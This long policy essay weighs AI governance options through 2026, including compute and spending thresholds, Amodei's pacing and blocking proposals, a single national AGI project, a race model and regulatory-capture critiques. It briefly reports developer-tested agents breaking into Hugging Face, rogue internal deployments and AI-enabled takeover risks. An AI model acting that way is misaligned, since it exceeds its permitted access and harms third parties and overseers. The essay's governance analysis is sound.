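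Training-compute thresholds have a technical problem, because developers can now make a model more able by using more computation when it answers. A model can work through a problem at length, or try it many times and keep the best attempt. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that this could raise a model below the threshold to the level of those above it, though a model as weak as GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more computation. A law can't easily count this computation, because it depends on what each user does with the model, which the developer can't know in advance. Ord suggests adding a second, lower threshold as a possible fix. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of rules that use these thresholds, none of them attaches any duty to computation used to run a model.

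Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. In May 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only the computation used in the main run. Their reasons were that later training usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and that developers repeat it so often that counting it every time would be impractical. Yet they also cited estimates that such improvements can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. Since then, leading companies have put far more computation into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, so the 1 per cent figure is a poor guide to their newest models. The EU's approach of adding up all the computation used to improve a model before release suits these models better.

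Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, then uses its answers to train a smaller "student" that is nearly as able, with much less computation. The student may stay below the 10^25 threshold. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, a law firm's note, argues that this may not get around the rules in Europe, because the AI Act also allows officials to use benchmarks and other technical evidence to decide that a model has high-impact capabilities. That is a good answer if officials know the student exists and have tested it, but counting computation was attractive because it required neither.

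Developers could also avoid the rules by spreading training over many sites. Some proposals would make data centres check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a large model, but a developer who split the training could stay under the limit at each site. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* cites SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as one such proposal.

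Defenders reply that an imprecise filter can still be useful. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* notes that although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones, the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. Heim and Koessler add that a developer who simply trains with less computation gets a weaker model, and that better algorithms make a threshold less effective only gradually, which gives officials time to adjust it. Their defence is convincing when thresholds are used, as they intend, to decide which developers to look at first, but it would not support a rule that treats every model below the threshold as safe. If a model trained well below the threshold matched larger ones on tests for weapons or hacking, that would be strong evidence that the filter had failed, and regulators would see it only if someone tested smaller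 models too.

### Thresholds on the company

A law can avoid some of these problems by basing its threshold on the developer instead of the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed duties for companies that spend above a certain amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. They think much of the danger comes from how a company works, including how it protects its secrets and uses its models internally. A company can't escape such a rule by distilling its best model into a smaller one, since the rule covers the company whatever it releases.

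A spending threshold also protects small firms more reliably than a computation threshold, which a start-up with a fixed budget can cross because computing prices fall. California and New York already combine a computation threshold with a financial one by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Judging whether this is enough to keep rules from burdening smaller rivals requires evidence on compliance costs.

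Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) also combines compute and financial thresholds. It would cover developers that train models above 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Its compute threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. When Anthropic endorsed that bill, it called California's threshold an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models. Anthropic adds that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on what models can do.

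Company thresholds can miss a small company with a dangerous model. If a group of thirty people distils a leading model through its public interface and releases the result, it will meet neither financial threshold. Anthropic's framework addresses this case indirectly by having large developers report attempts to copy their models. Relying on company thresholds is thus a fairly pure bet on a few developers. The thresholds work well while the most dangerous models come from the richest developers, but leave a gap as soon as that stops being true.

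### What Amodei asked for in June

The framework accompanied Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compared AI to aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve an aircraft's design before an airline can carry passengers in it, and Amodei wanted a similar agency to test frontier models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. President Trump had recently signed an order asking companies to voluntarily give the government early access to models, according to Quartz (2026).

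Under the framework, covered developers would publish a safety plan and a risk report every six months, report critical incidents within 15 days, and hire an independent evaluator with access to their unredacted reports. An agency could fine them in proportion to their worldwide revenue. It could also bar a developer from deploying further models until it fixed a violation, and in extreme cases require it to restrict models already in use.

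Anthropic offered lawmakers several options for limiting the agency's power to block models. One would let the agency act only by suing the company, with a fast track for emergencies. Another would let it act only on listed violations, such as a missing report, an evaluator with too little access, or an evaluation that found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not block a model just because its officials were worried. This is weaker than a licence, since a company may go ahead unless the agency has grounds to stop it, but stronger than OpenAI's proposal from eight days earlier. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan can't block a release.

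### What he added in November

In June the agency's remedies concerned deployment. By 30 November Amodei wanted the government to be able to stop training and internal use as well. The likely reason is that an AI system that helps build its successor can do harm before any customer uses it, as METR's warning about rogue deployments suggests.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

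1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as when they release it, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model, and officials can block its training as well as its release or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
4. A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency can extend the wait, and safety research is exempt.
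5. The government can block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei added that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm caused by their carelessness. Diario TI contrasts this with Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden much state law. The June framework had accepted federal override only if Congress passed rules at least as strict as the framework's. Anthropic's public position in November is therefore closer to its June position than to its October one.

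Mowshowitz supports the proposals on state law and liability but doubts that testing will have much effect, since the major companies already test their models before release. The power to block is meant to make testing more effective. Blocking for "unacceptable risk" requires someone to judge how much risk is acceptable, and Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks disputed judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so young. He still wants the government to have the power to block, since the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

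The 60 to 90 day wait is the most original of the five. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, while still allowing the ordinary use of AI to write code or filter data. A delay gives human researchers time to study a new model before it shapes the next one, according to Mynavi News. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait itself. It announced this a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

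Lifland's team at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how long the wait would delay automation. If it began in January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The six-week postponement of Anthropic's next training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. These are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and Lifland calls the assumptions generous. The estimates assume that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities. Under his version, a company that improved its models in many small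 steps might seldom have to wait.

For the fifth principle, Amodei prefers capability thresholds, while Lifland prefers a cap on the computation that companies may spend on AI research. Both are trying to slow the leaders. A cap is easier to check, for the same reasons that made training compute attractive in 2023, but a capability threshold responds to the danger itself. Amodei gives no figures for his thresholds and would let an expert agency set them, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that already tests AI models.

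## The case for national champions or a single project

A licensing office can hold back a company whose model looks dangerous, but the companies it supervises still compete with one another and with China. Some people therefore want the state to end domestic competition by running a single project itself, or at least to back a few national champions.

### What the state would do

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes the best-known version of a single project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. He expected the American government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He imagines something like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, which would not require nationalisation. The cloud companies, the AI developers and the government would form a joint venture, and the developers would merge into it more or less voluntarily.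 Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies could sell civilian products later, as Boeing did when it used its experience building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

American law may already allow much of this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which gives the president the power to compel companies to accept defence contracts and to control the distribution of the materials and services those contracts need. A government that used these powers to claim most of the advanced chips could effectively ban anyone else from training frontier models without buying any companies.

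The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI as the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All 12 members voted for the report. They wanted multi-year contracts for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI equipment, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Both measures would send money and scarce hardware to companies that already lead, so the programme would look much like a policy of national champions.

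China already supports several developers at once. In a joint report with another House committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that Chinese state policy and capital support the country's open-weight models as part of a deliberate strategy to make other countries depend on them. The committees are hostile to China and want the United States to build its own alternative, so China's support for its national champions has become an argument for American ones.

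State support can concentrate an economy even when that isn't the stated aim. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, China's leader, Xi Jinping, has consistently emphasised the importance of small and medium-sized firms. Yet between June 2021 and June 2024, state-owned companies' share of the market value of the 100 largest listed companies rose to 54 per cent, while private companies' share fell to 33 per cent. These figures cover only the largest listed companies, across all industries, and the pattern may not hold for AI developers.

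### Why one project might be safer

Aschenbrenner thinks security alone justifies a government project. If Chinese spies copy a model's weights (its trained parameters), the American lead disappears. The developer's safety precautions also stop mattering, because the thief doesn't have to follow them. He doubts that any private company could resist a major intelligence service that made the theft its top priority. Resisting would take extreme vetting, constant monitoring of staff and physical protection of data centres, and he thinks only the government can provide all of that.

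*America's Superintelligence Project*, a 2025 report, makes the same case more strongly, claiming that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, though it says that setting up a secure national project "wouldn't be easy" either. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, also thinks it entirely possible that China is stealing model weights now. These are suspicions, with no documented theft to support them. Wiblin also proposes a simpler remedy, a law requiring companies to fix their security before they train more powerful models.

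Rivals can catch up through distillation as well as theft. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, which distillation makes possible. A government project that sold no access would prevent this, but it would also keep its best models from everyone else.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a chief executive shouldn't command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, because he expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world initially. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, he argues, whereas the special governance arrangements at AI labs collapsed the first time anyone tested them. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent because, as he admits, Congress and even the vice president didn't know about it. He would require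 the Senate to confirm the officials in charge this time.

A single project could also choose to go slowly. Suppose safety tests on a new system give ambiguous results and the director wants to delay the next training run by three months. Separate companies would all have to agree to the delay, and one refusal could undo it. A single director with a comfortable lead over China could order it, and pooling every company's chips and researchers might lengthen that lead. Aschenbrenner thinks regulation would be too slow when the facts change every week. He is confident that start-ups would be worse than a government project, but not that the project would be competent.

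### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a mathematical version of the claim that fewer competitors means less danger. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

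A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. A large µ means skill decides the race and cutting corners helps little.

Start with teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If all of them take the same precautions, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε*se*/µ. Against that, it adds a risk of ε in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams reach equilibrium, the point at which none gains by changing its safety alone, when the two amounts are equal:

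*s* = µ/(*en*), or full safety if µ is at least *en*.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). With µ and *e* both at 1, it is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five. A team gains the same from cutting corners however many rivals it has, but the downside shrinks as rivals are added, because the team is less likely to win and so its carelessness is less likely to matter.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases where teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

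| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two throughout the table, except when skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

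Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge is usually the best way to reduce risk by changing the number of teams. But in their first formula, risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, so halving enmity reduces risk as much as halving the number of teams. At µ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 face the same 50 per cent risk as two teams with an enmity of 1. If four American companies merged to beat one Chinese rival, and the merger made the two sides much more hostile to each other, the world could be no safer.

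The result also depends on the assumption that safety work always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, commenters suggested that developers might need some kinds of safety to make a system work at all, and that the paper's model could include a government regulator.

A bigger limitation is that the model cannot represent a single project that is careless, misjudges its own safety, or uses a perfectly safe AI to dominate everyone else. A lone team in the model has no rivals, so it has no reason to take less than full precautions. The model can support the claim that racing is dangerous, but it assumes the competence that Aschenbrenner wasn't sure a government would have.

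In the model, teams that know more about one another's abilities are also never safer than teams that know nothing. That seems to count against embedded evaluators, who would help companies see how fast their rivals are moving. But the model doesn't include agreements between teams, and companies that want to agree on a slower pace need some way to check on one another. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make such agreements harder to reach.

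### Merging the companies in practice

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one Western project with several, taking China, spying and the White House into account. They find that only two of the effects have a clear direction. A single project would probably reduce racing among Western developers, and it would concentrate power.

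They expect a single project to reduce racing less than it seems, because teams inside it can still race each other. Competition also helps, because companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look more responsible. A government could also restrain several companies by regulation, but this part of the argument depends on regulation that works. Two years later Congress still hasn't passed a law to limit the race, which makes Aschenbrenner's impatience with regulation easier to understand.

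A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. Pooling chips might lengthen the American lead, and a long lead would let the country slow down at the critical moment. But China might respond by centralising too, and might do it faster. Bureaucracy could slow the American project, and China might try to slow it further, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Hadshar and Davidson also argue that a government that justified the merger by the need to beat China would find it hard to announce a pause, even if it had time to spare.

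A single project would have fewer systems to secure and could spend more on securing them. It would also be a much more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. Some weaknesses grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be easier to get into than several small ones. Hadshar and Davidson suspect that centralising would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and small states than from China, which has the skill to attack a hard target and would have more reason to try.

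Hadshar and Davidson tentatively oppose a single project because it would concentrate power. Separate companies have the expertise to expose one another's misconduct and a commercial reason to sell their best models widely. A single project would have no such rivals, and it would be closer to the government, since a president can pay close attention to one project more easily than to five. Among other dangers, this would make an AI-enabled coup easier. A well-designed project could let many companies adapt and sell its models, and Congress could limit how it spends its money. But officials could drop these policies, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Hadshar and Davidson hadn't seen a plan that would stop a project from ignoring its own checks once it was powerful enough.

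Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising is "probably net bad", and they warn against being very confident that it would be good. They acknowledge that they could be wrong if only one project can be made secure, if regulation won't slow the companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. Much also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10 per cent. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept most of their analysis and still want one project, provided they also thought the merger would slow the race, which Hadshar and Davidson doubt.

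They care more about how well each project is run than about how many there are. A single project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the best with many companies. Several projects could each be required to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model, which is close to what Amodei asked for in November 2026.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the government will step in whatever anyone advises. He presents the project as a forecast more than a recommendation, although one critic, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, thinks such forecasts help to cause the race they describe. *An AI Manhattan Project Is Not Inevitable* gives a long list of counterexamples, including electricity, steel, explosives and computers, which armies depend on but the American government mostly buys from private companies. Aschenbrenner thinks nuclear weapons,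 which no private company may own, are a better comparison. Which comparison fits depends on whether one advanced model can decide a war by itself or, like electricity, becomes useful through thousands of ordinary products. Hadshar and Davidson add that a government can be deeply involved through defence contracts and partnerships without merging the developers.

### How rivals might respond

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, object on different grounds. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that a Manhattan Project for AI assumes China will do nothing while the United States builds a weapon that could dominate it. They expect China to sabotage the project instead, starting with cyberattacks and going, if necessary, as far as strikes on data centres. They argue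 that any state seeking sole control of superintelligence should expect the same from its rivals, and they call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The three want the state to protect chips and model weights from terrorists and to make more chips at home. They object to an open bid for dominance, and would also object to a private company that looked likely to achieve it. A national project just makes the bid harder to deny, and a single large site is easier to find and attack.

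But their deterrent works only if China recognises the decisive stage of an American project in time to disrupt it. If AI systems speed up research inside data centres that look unchanged from outside, China might act too late, or attack an ordinary project by mistake.

### The White House and its favoured companies in 2026

Aschenbrenner expected officials in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 and begin asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. Officials did become more worried, but President Trump chose what he called "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign, according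 to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories promised four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keeps them from hacking other systems.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
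- A committee of independent directors receives the reports and oversees the whole process.

The Accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no government auditor or common way of testing. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text states that it "may make sense" to turn the commitments into law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump talked about AI that day as a contest with one winner and probably no second place. Aschenbrenner starts from the same premise, but the Accord has none of the arrangements he describes. It doesn't merge the companies, pool their chips, or give anyone in government the authority to order a delay. The companies gained public standing from it, but no money or protection from competitors.

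On 4 October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. Its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead. A briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), names the force's four leaders: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

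Ferguson's position is odd. The day after the signing, Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* that his agency was investigating several of the companies whose executives had just been at the White House.

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its models, and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic could refuse because it had many other customers, and the Pentagon could turn to other developers. In a single national project, the researchers would have had no other customers, and an official who wanted those uses would only have had to overrule them.

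Government favour can also protect an executive from his own board. Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, when its directors were reportedly preparing to remove him over a relationship that American officials considered an intelligence risk. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump had lobbied the directors himself, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Aschenbrenner expected state involvement to bring strict vetting to the companies that matter most, but in this case the president intervened for an executive whose board had doubts about him. Democrats, who take over Congress in January, have promised to investigate Nvidia's chip sales and the White House's ties to the industry.

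## The case that these strategies entrench the companies at the top

Embedded evaluators, licences and defence contracts all bring a few companies closer to the people who write the rules. Critics from very different political camps expect those companies to use their position to keep others out. That would entrench the companies now at the top, making them harder to displace. Most of these critics draw, knowingly or not, on two ideas from economics.

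### Why an industry might want rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He thought any industry with enough political power would try to control who can enter it. Limits on entry protect existing companies from the newcomers that a cash subsidy would attract. American import quotas on oil, for example, cost consumers $5 billion or more a year, and Stigler thought refiners preferred them to cash because they would have had to split the cash with every new refiner.

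Another of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not allowed a new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938. He also points to trucking, where the number of licensed carriers kept falling while truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for federal certificates.

Established companies can also use rules against a different product that competes with theirs. By the early 1930s railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared truck weight limits across the states and found looser limits where farmers owned more trucks, where railways carried goods over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. The first two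 results fit his theory. Regulators who cared only about the public would also have set looser limits where the roads were better.

Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though people now identify it with the idea. An appraisal in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, lists overclaiming as the first of the article's five core weaknesses. According to another ProMarket article (2021), industries have opposed new regulations too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins, but it is more useful for explaining what happens afterwards. For AI, that suggests worrying more about who lobbies and staffs a licensing agency ten years later than about who first proposes it.

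Stigler saw limits to what the largest companies could get from regulation. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to do better than their size would suggest. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption and the largest only 3.8 per cent. Anthropic responds to accusations that it seeks regulatory capture by pointing to the exemptions for smaller developers in the laws it has supported. Those exemptions do help small developers, but if Stigler's theory is right, a captured law would probably include some too.

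His theory largely leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle added them in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983). When a state closes its liquor shops on Sundays, Baptists support the law on moral grounds, and bootleggers gain because they face no legal competition that day. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the two groups never have to meet. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which leaves the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. Anthropic doesn't fit neatly into either group because it is both a safety advocate and a leading AI company.

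*AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for regulatory capture because the subject is technical, the stakes are high and a few companies hold most of the power. It defines capture as powerful organisations using regulations to enrich themselves unjustly, so a critic who accepts this definition has to show both that a company benefited from a rule and that the benefit was unjust. The paper also reviews proposals for preventing capture and finds them inadequate. Its argument is about risk, and showing that capture had happened would require evidence about particular laws.

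### The free-market case

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, expects any approval process to be slow and end in regulatory capture. In August 2026 he attacked a plan for a body modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. According to Freedom Bunker, he called it a "DMV for AI", after the offices that issue American driving licences, because models would have to queue for tests before release. He said aviation and drug regulators take years to approve products, and that similar delays for AI would let China win. He blamed Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, trace it to an essay that Hassabis published that summer.

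Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This addresses the concern that regulation slows growth better than the concern that it keeps out new competitors. Aircraft, Amodei's own comparison, are very safe and sell well, yet two companies make nearly all large airliners. Certification is only one reason, since designing an airliner costs billions anyway.

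Sacks made a different argument on 13 September, the day after Amodei first called for pacing. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reprints his reply, which was to "go ahead". He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a duopoly at the frontier by any reasonable measure, and could slow down whenever they liked without an approval process, relief from competition law, or inspectors for rivals who weren't at the frontier. He thought slowing down would also be good business, because a company whose model enabled a damaging cyberattack would face enormous liability claims, and customers dislike unpredictable models. In his view, the two companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down without conditions, but if they demanded their preferred rules first, everyone would know they were seeking regulatory capture.

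This is a reasonable test, and Anthropic has passed part of it. It has since delayed its next training run and announced a short wait before it uses new models in research, though no law required either. Sacks was unimpressed and, when Amodei published his November principles, asked whether Amodei knew what his own lobbyists had been pushing for. He had some grounds, because the company's October draft bill had put it on the defensive, according to *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026). But his test leaves out Amodei's main stated reason for wanting a law, that it would cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

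The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* compares today's frontier thresholds to the 50-employee minimum in a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed during the Great Depression. Swope wanted companies of at least that size to form trade associations that would keep prices high. His plan helped inspire the National Recovery Administration, a New Deal agency that let industries write their own codes of competition until the Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935.

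I doubt that this parallel carries much weight, because Swope could safely ignore a workshop with 49 employees.

 

An AI company just below a threshold may be only a year away from being a serious competitor to Anthropic, and a cartel won't last long if such companies are free to undercut it.

The magazine's more telling example is the railways, which had agreed on high prices but kept cheating with secret rebates. They lobbied for a law that made them publish their rates, which let each one catch the others. Embedded evaluators would similarly expose companies that broke a promise to slow down, and would work equally well whether the companies had agreed to be careful or to save money. The magazine suspects the motive is money. Training costs so much that AI companies lose a lot of money, and a joint slowdown would let them spend less without fear that a rival would overtake them. That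 motive fits OpenAI, whose losses were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, better than Anthropic, which Karpf says had two profitable quarters in a row.

Erick Erickson's column on Townhall argues that incumbents should prefer audits to liability, because audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily afford and a start-up can't, whereas liability grows with what a product does. The argument is good, though Amodei has since said that companies must remain liable for their carelessness. The column is less reliable on facts. It says that the Civil Aeronautics Board approved no new trunk airline in 40 years, which Stigler's article confirms for the first 33. It also says that Dustin Moskovitz led Anthropic's first funding round, but Anthropic's 2021 announcement named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor. Erickson admits that Anthropic's own Claude wrote almost all of the column,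 including its verdict that the company seems to be running a campaign for regulatory capture. Claude had been asked to pull the threads together, and its verdict is not firsthand evidence of Anthropic's intentions.

### The open-source case

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, worries more about who gets to use the technology than about market share. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never do harm. Regulators who insist on safe models will therefore end up keeping the models from the public and allowing access only through narrow services such as ChatGPT, while people inside the companies keep the full version. Those insiders can retrain it, study how it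 works and use it to build a better one, so he expects their advantage to grow.

Howard expects everyone who wants power to seek access to the technology or control over it. Some will steal the models, and some will spend the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train one. Others will seek jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which could become the most powerful group in the world because it would decide who may build the technology.

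Howard then considers two futures. If AI stops improving, licences will have been unnecessary and will have led to some capture of a fairly valuable market, which he says "we can live with". If AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, licences will have put it in the hands of a few. So the policy does the most damage in the future its supporters designed it for. Sacks mostly doubts that the danger is as great as Amodei claims, but Howard's argument applies even if the danger is that great.

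Howard would regulate uses of AI. People who cause harm with it would be liable, anyone connecting it to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and governments would protect places such as chemical laboratories. Everyone else could use open models to defend themselves. The American Conservative describes a company defending itself this way. It writes that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Claude's safeguards blocked questions about hacking, so Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM, an open Chinese model.

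The same attack also weakens Howard's claim that developing a model can't be a harmful activity because a model can't cause harm until someone uses it. A developer was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face, and no customer was involved. A test could count as a kind of use, but a law about products and customers would have missed it. Howard also thought there was plenty of time, and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1 per cent. That assumption looks much less safe now that METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

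Two of his claims are also in tension. He says that limits on training can't work, since people could pool their gaming computers to train a model together, and that the limits would shut nearly everyone out. Both can be true if the limits stop only people who obey the law. But the easier it is to train a model without a licence, the less power a licence gives the companies that hold one.

### The anti-monopoly case

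Critics on the left want more regulation of AI companies and don't trust the companies to write it. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to require every company to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would burden Anthropic very little but force its rivals to change. Karpf also thinks Amodei puts his business ahead of his fears, since they didn't lead him to delay selling shares. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's October draft bill, which leaked a month after Karpf wrote this, fits his prediction, but the company's stricter November principles don't.

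Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, takes a similar view of the companies' sincerity. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says many of their views about safety are "very genuinely held", but that they are spending huge sums and "don't have huge moats". Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Customers can run open-weight models on their own computers for less money, and many of these models come from China. Much like the railways when trucks appeared, the makers of closed models are losing business to a cheaper substitute and have a public reason to restrict it.

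Other critics in this camp worry more that no law will pass. Amba Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, called the US Senate's nine AI "insight forums" a "stalling tactic" that diverted the momentum for regulation into a closed process dominated by industry. They see capture in a long list of proposals with no enforceable law, whereas Sacks would see it in an AI licensing law.

Researchers who study lobbying on AI tend to share the second worry. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on 17 interviews with experts, who mostly feared that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that pursued some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting as a way industry gets what it wants, and ten mentioned influence over academics. Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies can also gain legal influence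 through technical work, by presenting evaluation frameworks and alignment techniques as answers to public concerns.

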